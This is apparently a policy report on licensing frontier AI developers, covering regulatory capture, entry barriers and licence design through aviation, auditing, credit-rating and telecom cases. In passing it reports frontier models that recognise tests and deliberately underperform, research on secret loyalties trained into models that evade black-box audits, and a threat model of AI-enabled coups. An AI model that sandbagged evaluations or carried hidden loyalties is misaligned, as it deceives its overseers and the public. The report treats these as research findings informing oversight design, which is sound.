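These disagreements matter because the companies' biggest source of influence, according to one researcher who spoke to Wei and colleagues, is the impression of an industry consensus. A regulator that hears two leading developers contradict each other has to look at the evidence. But rivalry protects the public only where the companies' interests differ, and all of them would probably like lower fees, slower inspections of their own laboratories and expensive conditions for newcomers.

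Most of the people interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected regulatory capture to make rules too weak. Only three discussed companies using policy to limit competition, and one of those thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A licensing regime could go wrong in both ways at once, by setting demanding conditions for getting a licence and then treating licence holders leniently.

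Groups outside the AI industry would also try to influence the regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies to lobby as AI threatens their work. A single powerful agency would give them all one place to lobby. They might, for example, ask it to require a licensed professional to check everything an AI system produces in their field. If these groups captured the regulator, AI would become less useful without becoming safer.

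### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing who did this work on the government's behalf but were paid by the company.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. Those officials left MCAS out of their report, and pilots' manuals in the United States did not mention it. Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and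 Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on grossly underfunded oversight, which government inspectors had repeatedly criticised beforehand. The FAA knew too little to ask the right questions, and the people with the knowledge it lacked worked for Boeing. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and strengthened these employees' protection from company pressure.

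An AI regulator would face a harder technical problem than the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Aircraft engineers know that a critical system should not depend on one sensor, so a well-staffed FAA could have caught the flaw. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether an AI model will behave safely outside a test. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it. More inspectors would help, but they would not have an established body of engineering to apply.

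The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect, because none of the three bills in Congress relies on a developer's own employees to certify its models for the government, although each company hires its own auditor under the White House accord. Foreign regulators also provided a check on the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and the European Union could restrict an AI model that the United States had approved.

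### Too few auditors to punish

A regulator can also lose its independence because closing any of the firms it oversees would do too much harm. Until 2002, five accounting firms audited nearly all large American companies. Prosecutors indicted one of them, Arthur Andersen, that March for destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after hiding its debts. Clients left within weeks. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

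That same year, prosecutors had strong evidence against KPMG, one of the remaining four, which had sold tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors considered indicting the firm, but officials worried about what would happen if only three large firms remained. KPMG instead admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor, and the government agreed to drop the charge if the firm complied with the agreement. Prosecutors did charge individual executives.

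The problem grows quickly as the number of firms falls. If *n* equal firms serve a market and one closes, each remaining firm has to grow by 1/(*n* − 1) to serve the closed firm's customers.

| Firms before the closure | Share of customers who must move | Growth needed at each surviving firm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |

The situation in auditing was worse, because conflict-of-interest rules stop an accounting firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services. A large company might have had only one or two eligible auditors left. A regulator overseeing three leading AI developers would be in a similar position. If it withdrew one licence, the other two would need 50% more computing capacity to take over the closed company's work, unless they could rent its data centres.

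Auditing is a poor analogy for AI in other ways. Public companies must have an audit by law, whereas most customers can manage for a while with an older or weaker AI model. An accounting firm's business depends on its reputation, so a criminal charge can destroy the firm before trial. A company that sells a product is more likely to survive a charge, as Boeing did after prosecutors charged it in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government over the 737 MAX.

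An AI regulator could also punish a company without closing it, by blocking one model, limiting the next training run or keeping inspectors in the laboratory at the company's expense. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month instead of shutting the factory. The US government has already acted against a leading AI developer, with a June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

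That order came from officials worried about national security, so it is weak evidence of whether a regulator would enforce routine safety rules against a company it depended on. The more work federal agencies give to one developer's models, the harder it will be to suspend those models. A regulator could prepare for a suspension by requiring each licensee to have a plan for moving its customers to a competitor, much as large banks must plan for their own failure.

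### Making the regulator harder to capture

Skilled public staff would help most by reducing the regulator's dependence on companies for information. If the regulator employed 200 specialists at a total cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $100 million a year, or 5 percent of the cost of a $2 billion model. Ball doubts that Congress would reliably provide the money, though he accepts that the American and British AI institutes have recruited able people despite government pay.

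Fees from licence holders could cover the regulator's costs but might make it dependent on the firms it licenses. Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and its own performance targets. Congress could avoid such negotiations by writing a formula for the fee into the licensing law.

The staff would also need good access to the models. Mehta proposes measuring outside testing by multiplying each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access. Access to everything inside the model counts as 1 and access only through an ordinary API counts as 0.2, so a fully independent team that spent 1,000 hours testing a model through the API would get credit for 200. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, but publishing such a figure would make it harder for a company to advertise thousands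 of hours of superficial testing.

Cooling-off rules would make the promise of a job less valuable. Federal law already bars former officials from representing a company on specific matters they handled, and many senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. They can still take the job and give advice behind the scenes. A two-year ban on working for any licence holder would be much stronger, but it could deter good applicants, especially since knowledge in this field goes out of date quickly. The government could pay former officials their full salaries during the ban. If 30 officials earning $200,000 a year left annually, this would cost $12 million for each year's group.

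If the regulator published its decisions, test results and a log of its meetings, outsiders could see whether it treats companies alike. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much. Published reasons can also mislead. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The study's author thinks agencies often cite comments mainly to protect a decision in court.

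Courts put more pressure on a regulator to approve models than to refuse them. A company that loses a licence has a clear injury and can sue. A member of the public who thinks an approval was reckless usually has to show a concrete personal injury, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong. Federal courts also generally will not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. An official who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore approve too many models.

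Congress could correct part of this imbalance by letting states, competitors and affected groups challenge approvals, as some environmental laws let citizens sue polluters and agencies. The Constitution would still require challengers to show a concrete injury. Competitors might sue just to delay a rival's launch, but a short filing deadline and a fast decision would limit that abuse.

### Competing private verifiers

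Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and that AI developers be required to buy oversight from one of them. In their example, an expert panel would license regulators that can show with high confidence that a model does not help people make biological weapons. The regulators could use their own methods and would compete on price and efficiency, but any that missed the government's safety goals would lose its licence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

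Hadfield and Clark support private regulators mainly because they think private companies could attract money and engineers to develop better ways of testing AI, while government agencies are badly placed to do this. The government would also have fewer organizations to oversee, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. That second advantage largely disappears at the frontier, where there are already only a few developers. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three developers would struggle to support a competitive market in regulators.

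Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that earned a private body's certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from models it used itself. Private bodies would audit the developers every year, and a government commission would audit the private bodies.

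Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient verifier. To discourage this, he proposes that if a verifier loses its licence for negligence, all its clients should lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. But the government might hesitate to use this penalty for the same reason prosecutors hesitated with KPMG. The table shows the problem for six equal developers divided evenly among the verifiers.

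| Verifiers | Clients each | Revenue a verifier loses if one client leaves | Developers that lose protection if one verifier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

With two verifiers, the government could not punish one without exposing half the industry to lawsuits. With six, it could punish one easily, but each verifier would depend entirely on a single client and would have a strong financial reason not to fail it. Verifiers that also worked for banks, hospitals or smaller AI companies would depend less on any one developer.

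Ball suggests requiring verifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. Such rules deal with employees' personal interests, but the verifier would still need the developer's business.

### Who pays the verifier

An experiment with pollution audits suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and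 the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Checking an AI audit would also be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because evaluators can reasonably disagree about what a test result means. A second team could still repeat the tests on the same model if the developer were required to keep a copy.

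Ball thinks philanthropists would readily fund private governance bodies. Verifiers would then depend for money on donors instead of clients, and some of those donors have made their money in AI or hold strong views about it. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into a fund, and the regulator would assign its verifier and replace it every few years. Since verifiers would no longer compete to please developers, the regulator would have to reward good work another way, for example by giving more assignments to verifiers that find flaws it has planted. It should still assign verifiers by lot within each qualified group, so that an official who wanted to please a company could not send it a lenient one.

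## Who gets a licence and whether newcomers can enter

Even an honest, well-staffed regulator could keep newcomers out by accident. The risk would depend largely on which companies need a licence, what they must show to get one, and whether the law limits the number of licences. Existing American laws offer little guidance. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of the three requires developers to get permission. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

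### What should trigger the requirement

Training compute is a less simple trigger for a licence than it looks. A law can state the threshold as a single number, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that number might or might not include. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the successful run and 2 × 10^25 on failed attempts, it needs a licence under a 10^26 threshold only if the failures count. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If the law left these questions open, a company near the threshold would choose whichever interpretation kept it below.

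Measured capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is a poor basis for deciding who needs permission to train a model, since dangerous abilities may appear only during training. Developers may also avoid testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, if finding one means they must apply for a licence. The regulator could prevent this by having independent evaluators run the tests.

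Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the company. In their sample wording, the rules would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Accountants can measure spending, and it changes more slowly than training methods do. A company might try to stay under the threshold by splitting its budget among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. With so few developers near the frontier, such a split would also be easy to notice.

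Covering the whole company would also let the regulator deal with dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a new training method, or an employee could sabotage the developer's safety systems unnoticed. The developer could also run a capable agent that lacks information about pathogens alongside a weaker model that has it, and the two together might be more dangerous than either alone.

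A spending trigger's main weakness is that it would miss a developer that builds something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. A law could combine triggers, but its effect on small companies would depend heavily on whether a developer had to meet all of them or only one. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares a start-up that has a powerful model but few customers. A law that required a licence from any developer that either spent $1 billion or had a model that failed an independent danger test would cover that start-up, and it would then bear the costs that the spending threshold was meant to spare small companies.

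### What an applicant would have to show

An applicant would probably have to satisfy the regulator on security, safety testing, governance and finances. Security is the easiest to check by experiment, since the regulator could hire a team to try to steal the applicant's model weights and see how far it got. For safety testing, the applicant could write down before a training run which results would make it stop, and evaluators could later repeat the tests.

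Governance is harder to judge from documents. The possible duties that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention include having a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, and independent auditors for high-stakes decisions. A company can create the risk officer's post in a week, so better evidence would be a case in which the officer delayed a launch and the board backed the decision, but a new company would have no such history.

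A financial test could be useful because a developer about to run out of money has strong reasons to release a model early and might lay off the people who guard its weights. The regulator could require enough cash to secure the models and wind the company down over, say, six months. If it required several years of profits, only the existing leaders could apply, and perhaps not all of them.

### Three ways to hand out licences

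Under most proposals, anyone who meets the standard would get a licence. If Congress instead fixed the number of licences, the government could auction them or have officials choose who gets them.

| | Anyone who meets the standard | Auction of a fixed number | Official choice of a fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Passing the regulator's tests | Expecting high profits | Convincing officials |
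| How existing companies could game it | Push for tests that only they can pass | Buy a spare licence to keep a rival out | Lobby, and hire former officials |
| How newcomers could game it | Prepare for the test and little else | Bid more than they can pay, then renegotiate | Promise more than they can deliver |
| Who loses unfairly | Firms that cannot afford a long wait | Careful firms with higher costs | Firms without connections |

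An auction would give the public some of the profit. But a company may bid the most because it expects to face the least competition or to spend the least on safety. Requiring every bidder to pass the safety test first would help with safety spending but not with the lack of competition.

An existing firm can profit from outbidding a newcomer for a licence and leaving it unused. Under the earlier formula for firms that choose quantities, a monopolist earns 1/4 per period, and each of two competing firms earns 1/9. If the government auctions a second licence, a newcomer will pay up to 1/9, or 0.11 per period, while the monopolist will pay up to 1/4 − 1/9, or 0.14, to keep the newcomer out. With two existing firms and a third licence for sale, the newcomer will pay up to 0.063. Each existing firm would lose only 0.049 if the newcomer won, so neither would outbid it alone, but together they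 could offer up to 0.097. A limit of one licence per company would stop existing firms from buying licences to block entry, as would a rule that holders lose licences they do not use.

Britain used both a limit and a reservation when it auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks in 2000. Four operators already served the country and each bidder could win only one licence, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer. The government also barred the four from bidding for the licence with the most spectrum. Thirteen companies took part, and after 150 rounds over seven weeks the winning bids totalled £22.5 billion. A company backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong won the reserved licence for £4.4 billion, which was more than three of the four established operators paid for theirs. It opened a network called 3 in 2003.

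The Netherlands held a similar auction that July, but it offered five licences in a market with five existing operators and set none aside for a newcomer. Most potential newcomers saw little chance of winning and either stayed away or joined an existing operator. The only newcomer that bid soon gave up. The five operators won all the licences, and the government raised about €170 per inhabitant, compared with about €650 in Britain. Investors had also become less enthusiastic about telecoms shares by July, so the difference in auction design does not explain the whole gap.

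In December 2000 Swedish officials chose four companies to receive mobile phone licences almost free, largely on the basis of how much of the country each applicant promised to cover. Telia, the former state monopoly, was not chosen. The winners had promised to reach more than 99 percent of the population by the end of 2003, but they missed the deadline, and one gave up before building a network. AI companies competing for a limited number of licences would have the same reason to exaggerate, and their safety promises would be harder to check than phone coverage. Officials would have to withdraw licences from companies that broke their promises, or applicants would soon learn that they could exaggerate without penalty.

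### When the threat of entry is enough

A market with few firms may still serve customers well if other firms can easily enter. In 1982, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even a monopolist must keep its price down to its average cost if outsiders can enter freely and leave without losing money. They called such a market perfectly contestable.

Suppose one airline serves a route and charges far more than the flights cost. Another airline can bring in a plane, undercut it, and profit until the first cuts its fares, then move the plane to another route. An airline that expects this will keep its fares low from the start, without a competitor having to enter.

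The threat depends on how much of its money the newcomer could get back. Let *S* be the part of the entry cost it cannot recover, π its monthly profit at the existing price, and *T* the number of months before the existing firm responds. A brief visit to the market pays only if

π*T* > *S*.

If the newcomer buys a plane for $100 million and can resell it for $99 million, *S* is $1 million. At a profit of $500,000 a month, the newcomer needs a little over two months to come out ahead.

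Suppose an AI company spends $2 billion on a model and could recover $500 million by selling its chips. It could not expect to recover much by selling the model, since anyone may be able to download one as good a few months later, so *S* is about $1.5 billion. At a profit of $100 million a month, the company would need about 15 months to recover *S*, but the leaders can change their prices within a day. An established developer can therefore charge well above its costs without attracting a rival that hopes for a quick profit. Even airlines turned out to be less contestable than the theory assumed. After the United States deregulated fares, economists found that actual competitors on a route lowered fares more than potential competitors did.

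Newcomers can still enter the market and stay if they have a better model or a cheaper way to train one, as DeepSeek did. But a licence would add more costs that they could not recover, such as an application fee and the money spent on staff during a long review. An annual fee based on revenue would discourage entry less than the same amount due in advance. Newcomers that rent chips on short contracts instead of buying them also lose less if they fail.

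### What happened to prices and investment in mobile phones

Mobile networks are a useful comparison because they need licences, cost billions to build and usually have only three or four operators. In *Evaluating Market Consolidation in Mobile Communications*, Genakos, Valletti and Verboven (2017) compared operators' prices and accounts in 33 OECD countries from 2002 to 2014 as the number of competitors changed. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2017), they estimated that a merger of two operators in a market of four equal ones would raise customers' bills by 16.3 percent on average and each operator's investment by 19.3 percent, compared with no merger.

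More investment per operator does not necessarily mean more in total. Four operators investing 100 each would invest 400 together, while three investing 119.3 each would invest about 358, or about 11 percent less. This calculation uses only the average estimate, and Genakos and colleagues called the effect on total investment inconclusive in the version published in 2018. Their finding that prices rise is firmer.

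If AI followed the same pattern, going from four licensed developers to three would give each a larger budget and raise prices for customers, without clearly increasing research across the industry. The larger budgets could help if they funded better security, but they could also fund bigger training runs, which people who want to slow development would see as a drawback. The study can't show which would happen, because mobile operators mostly invest in capacity and coverage, which carry no risk of a system escaping human control.

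The number of British operators has fallen since the auction. Two of the original four merged their British businesses in 2010. The European Commission blocked a merger between 3 and O2 in 2016, but 3 merged with Vodafone in 2025, after the two promised to invest £11 billion in their network. The reserved licence therefore gave Britain an additional competitor for about two decades but did not keep the number of operators at five.

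### Open registration and the credit-rating agencies

The market for credit ratings, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, is a good test of whether open licensing is enough to bring in competitors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rules in 1975 and counted only those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). For the next three decades, other rating agencies needed the SEC staff's approval to get the same status, and the SEC had no formal published criteria for granting it.

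Congress tried to open the market with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. Any agency can now apply, and the SEC must register those that meet the statutory requirements, unless an agency lacks the money and management to produce ratings with integrity or has done something that would justify suspending it. The law does not limit the number of agencies, and ten had registered by the end of 2024. The shares of the three largest come from an SEC staff report (2025), except the 2012 figure, which comes from Carrier Management.

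| Ratings outstanding | Share of the three largest |
|---|---|
| All ratings, 2007 | 98.8% |
| All ratings, end of 2012 | 96.5% |
| All ratings, end of 2023 | 94.2% |
| Without government bonds, end of 2023 | 78.6% |
| Asset-backed securities, end of 2023 | 67.2% |

In 16 years of open registration, the big three's combined share of all ratings fell by less than five percentage points. That figure hides some competition elsewhere in the market, because government bonds make up more than three-quarters of all ratings and newcomers have hardly entered that part. DBRS and Kroll, two medium-sized agencies, each rated more than 40 percent of new American mortgage-backed securities by value in 2023, far more than S&P or Moody's. But the big three still earned 91.9 percent of the industry's revenue that year. In Britain, they had 91.6 percent of the market in 2024, according to figures in the FCA's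 *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

The SEC's staff attribute much of the problem to private rules and habits. Many fund managers' contracts require ratings from agencies they list by name, usually the big three, and some bond indices do the same. An opinion piece in Open Banker gives the example of CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, which accepts only the big three's ratings in several investment programmes. A licensed agency that isn't on these lists has trouble finding customers, and without customers it has trouble getting onto the lists.

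Large buyers could make it hard for new AI developers to compete, even with a licence. If banks, insurers and federal agencies wrote contracts that named three approved companies, a fourth company's licence would be worth little. The government could at least open its own contracts to any licensed developer that met the technical requirements.

Rules meant to protect the public can also hurt small agencies more than large ones. An agency may not issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the previous year. An agency with $20 million in revenue would reach the limit with a $2 million client, while one the size of S&P, with $3.3 billion, would reach it only with a $330 million client. The SEC once gave Kroll a temporary exemption. In March 2026 it refused one to Egan-Jones, a small agency that had received an unusually large order, as Bloomberg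 Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reports. The rule has a good purpose, since an agency that depends on one client may rate it too favourably. An AI regulator would face the same conflict if it limited how much a developer could earn from one customer.

### How a fixed cost weighs on a small company

Suppose a licence holder needs 80 extra people for security, testing and legal work, at $400,000 each, or $32 million a year. It also pays $8 million for outside audits and $10 million for secure equipment, bringing the total to $50 million. Suppose also that an established developer spends $10 billion a year on AI and an entrant spends $100 million. The table also shows what happens if the regulator scales its demands so that a company pays $10 million plus 0.4 percent of its spending.

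| Company's yearly spending | Burden of a fixed $50 million | Burden of the scaled cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $2 billion | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | 50% | 10.4% |

As a share of budget, the fixed cost is a hundred times larger for the small entrant, which would have to raise 50% more money to do the same research. Scaling the cost reduces it to about a tenth of the entrant's budget without changing what the large company pays.

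Supporters of licensing can reply that training costs would keep out far more companies than the licence would. The small entrant in this example, with $100 million, can't pay for a $2 billion frontier model with or without a licence, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold would not cover it. A company able to compete at the frontier would spend at least $2 billion, so the extra $50 million would add at most 2.5 percent.

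That reply is strong as long as training stays expensive. If someone found a way to train a frontier model for $100 million, the licence could become the largest barrier to entry, just as competing was about to get easier. The regulator could exempt such a company because it spent so little, but the company's model might be as dangerous as the leaders' models. Alternatively, the regulator could require a licence and impose the 50 percent burden. Scaling the licence's cost to the company's size would make this choice easier, though some security work costs about the same for a company of any size.

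The reply also covers only the cost of compliance, not the cost of waiting for approval. A newcomer that spends $100 million a month on staff and computers and has no older models to sell would lose $300 million during a three-month wait, six times the yearly compliance cost. A firm deadline for decisions might therefore help newcomers more than a lower fee.

A sharp threshold would also lead some companies to keep their spending just below it. Under the fixed charge, a company that raised its research spending from $999 million to $1.001 billion would owe $50 million for spending an extra $2 million. Phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion would give companies less reason to hold back.

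### Renewing and revoking a licence

Renewal checks whether a holder still meets the standard, but if the number of licences is fixed, it also decides whether outsiders get a chance. Making holders compete for their licences every two years would discourage complacency, but none would want to build a secure data centre designed to last ten years if it could lose its licence after two. Holders could instead keep their licences for as long as they passed frequent inspections, and the government could issue more when qualified applicants appeared.

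The credit rating agency Egan-Jones shows how slowly a company can recover from losing a licence. In 2013 it became the first agency to lose its approved status, according to *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*. The SEC had accused it of lying in its application, and withdrew its registration for asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones could still rate companies and could reapply after 18 months.

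Egan-Jones submitted its latest application in October 2025. The law gives the SEC 90 days to approve an application or start formal proceedings, and 120 days in total to finish, which can be extended by 90. But the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026) counts from 14 January 2026, when the last of the paperwork arrived. The SEC refused the application on 12 August, 210 days later, the maximum allowed. It had questioned the company's resources and the validity of its references from investors. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected it could address any concerns. A rating agency can tolerate a seven-month wait, but an AI model would probably be out of date by then.

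The big three rating agencies have never lost their registration, although the government commission on the 2008 financial crisis blamed them for giving top ratings to risky mortgage bonds. The harshest restriction on any of them probably came in 2015, when S&P agreed not to rate one type of commercial mortgage bond for a year. Like the prosecutors who spared KPMG, the SEC may have been reluctant to remove one of so few firms.

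An AI developer that lost its licence would still have a powerful model's weights on its servers, with fewer staff to guard them and possibly creditors who wanted to sell them. Bankruptcy law could also obstruct the regulator. In 1996 NextWave bid $4.7 billion for American mobile licences set aside for smaller companies, paid about a tenth of it and later went bankrupt. The Federal Communications Commission cancelled the licences for non-payment and auctioned them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law forbade the cancellation. An AI licensing law should therefore state who takes custody of the weights when a developer fails, and bar creditors from selling them to an unlicensed buyer.

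### Selling a licence in a merger

A company that knows it can sell its licence if it fails has less to lose by entering, so a complete ban on transfers would discourage newcomers. But unrestricted transfers would let the largest developers buy out each newcomer. The regulator could allow sales to any qualified company without a licence and examine sales to existing licence holders much more strictly.

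Competition authorities have taken different views of similar mergers between mobile operators. The European Commission cleared mergers that reduced four operators to three in Austria, Ireland and Germany, while one in Denmark failed in 2015 over concerns about prices and competition, according to VoxEU's *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications*. In Italy, the Commission required the merging companies to sell assets to a new operator, Iliad, which launched in 2018 and had more than 10 million mobile customers within six years.

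The same approach failed in the United States. The economics consultancy Compass Lexecon (2023) describes how officials approved the merger of Sprint and T-Mobile in 2020 on condition that the companies sell assets to Dish Network. Dish was supposed to become the new fourth operator, but in 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for about $40 billion and gave up on running a complete network of its own. It could make more by selling its licences than by competing, and the same might be true of a new AI developer with a scarce licence.

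AI companies can also combine without a merger. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the start-up Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. A rule about company sales would not cover such a deal, so the regulator would need to review any transaction that moved most of a developer's researchers, model weights or computing capacity to another licence holder.

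### Provisional licences and public computing

A credit rating agency that applies to register for a new class of securities in the United States needs references from at least two large investors who have used its ratings for the past three years. It can build that record because it may issue ratings without registering. If training without a licence were illegal, a new AI developer could not get experience this way, and so could not qualify for a licence that required it.

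Britain has dealt with a similar problem in banking by letting new banks, since 2013, get a licence before they are fully ready. A new bank can usually hold no more than £50,000 in deposits while it hires staff and finishes its systems, which it normally has a year to do. Investors are more willing to pay for the systems once the bank has a licence, and little can go wrong with so little money on deposit.

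A provisional AI licence could let a newcomer train one model up to a set size, in a data centre the regulator had already approved, and show it only to evaluators. If the model and the company passed, the regulator would grant the full licence by a fixed date. These restrictions would contain harm less reliably than the £50,000 limit does for a bank, because that limit caps depositors' losses, while a small training run can still produce a dangerous model. The regulator would need to test the model during training and be able to stop the run.

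Public computing could reduce what a newcomer stands to lose. A government cluster with strong security would let a company rent chips and security, and leave if its model failed. The cluster would have to be much larger than governments have planned so far. In 2023, a US task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a national AI research resource, including data, user training and support. The entire budget would cover roughly one $2 billion model. Officials would also have to choose who got the computing time, which carries the same risk of favouritism as choosing licence holders. They could limit this risk by giving small amounts to many applicants and larger amounts only to teams whose early models did well on tests the teams had not seen.

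## Whether several developers protect against a coup

An open market with several developers would help customers and might also help protect democracy. Hadshar and Davidson prefer several AI projects to one mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power. Their worst case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes the state by using AI in place of the many people whose cooperation it would once have needed.

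The plotters in an ordinary coup need soldiers, police officers and officials to obey them. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. The plotters could be a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company. The paper describes three dangers:

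- **Loyalty to one leader.** A leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone trains an AI system to serve a particular person or group and hides this from its users. The system might later pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI that is much better at planning, hacking or designing weapons than anything their opponents can use.

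Secret loyalties have so far been found mostly in the laboratory. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, but that this may change soon.

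Rival developers could reduce all three dangers. They could inspect one another's models, supply the people resisting a coup, give officials a second source of advice, and refuse an unlawful order.

### Inspecting a rival's models

Forethought expects secret loyalties to be easier to install unnoticed if there is only one project, because fewer independent experts could expose them. Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried a limited form of outside inspection in 2025, when they tested each other's public models and published the results, though they were not looking for secret loyalties.

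Inspectors would need much better access than customers have. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made small models that covertly favoured one politician and examined them from the outside. Five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician the model served, and even then none succeeded in more than 17 percent of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. Frontier models are far larger, so the figures may not apply to them, but a rival with only an ordinary API account would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty.

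Few companies would willingly show a competitor their training data, which reveals much of what they know. They might let a team of specialists from several developers inspect it in a secure room and report only evidence of tampering. The regulator could first test the team's competence on models built with hidden behaviours, such as the 56 in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), whose hidden behaviours include secret geopolitical loyalties.

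The inspectors' findings would also have to reach someone outside the plotters' control. Inspectors who reported only to an agency under the president would offer little protection against a president who had ordered a developer to make its AI loyal to him.

### Helping the defenders

If plotters used AI to attack government networks, another developer could give the defenders a system of similar strength. That developer would need spare computing power and a model nearly as capable as the leading developer's. The defenders would also need to have installed and tested the model beforehand, because agencies can take months to approve software for classified networks.

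A plotter might be able to cut off this help. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so someone who controlled a large cloud company might disable more than one developer that depends on its data centres. Defenders may also fail even with an equally capable model if AI makes attack much easier than defence.

Rival developers can also help before any attack by giving officials and the public another source of advice. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. If they all used one model with a secret loyalty, it could slant intelligence reports and draft regulations in many agencies at once. With several suppliers, an agency could ask two models the same question and investigate suspicious differences between the answers.

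This works only if people compare the answers and the models are not all slanted the same way. The public also needs access to models nearly as good as the best ones. Competition gives companies a reason to sell such models, but they can still use a new one internally for months before selling it.

### Refusing an unlawful order

A developer can refuse to take part in a coup by declining a contract or by training its models to reject certain tasks, but it has to do this before delivery. In the litigation over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, nobody disputes that the company has no back door into its Claude models once they are running in a national security system.

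Having several developers can make refusal less effective. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order. A single developer would then block the order 80 percent of the time. If there were four developers and the plotters needed only one to comply, all four would have to refuse to block the order, which would happen about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

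Plotters are much more likely to be blocked by a refusal if they need all four companies' models. An army might use one company's models for communications, another's for transport, a third's for intelligence and a fourth's for weapons. If no company's system could replace another at short notice, a single refusal would leave the plotters without one of these functions. At least one of the four would refuse 99.8 percent of the time. Governments get this protection only if they divide important work among suppliers that can't easily replace each other, which conflicts with the usual advice to have a backup for every supplier.

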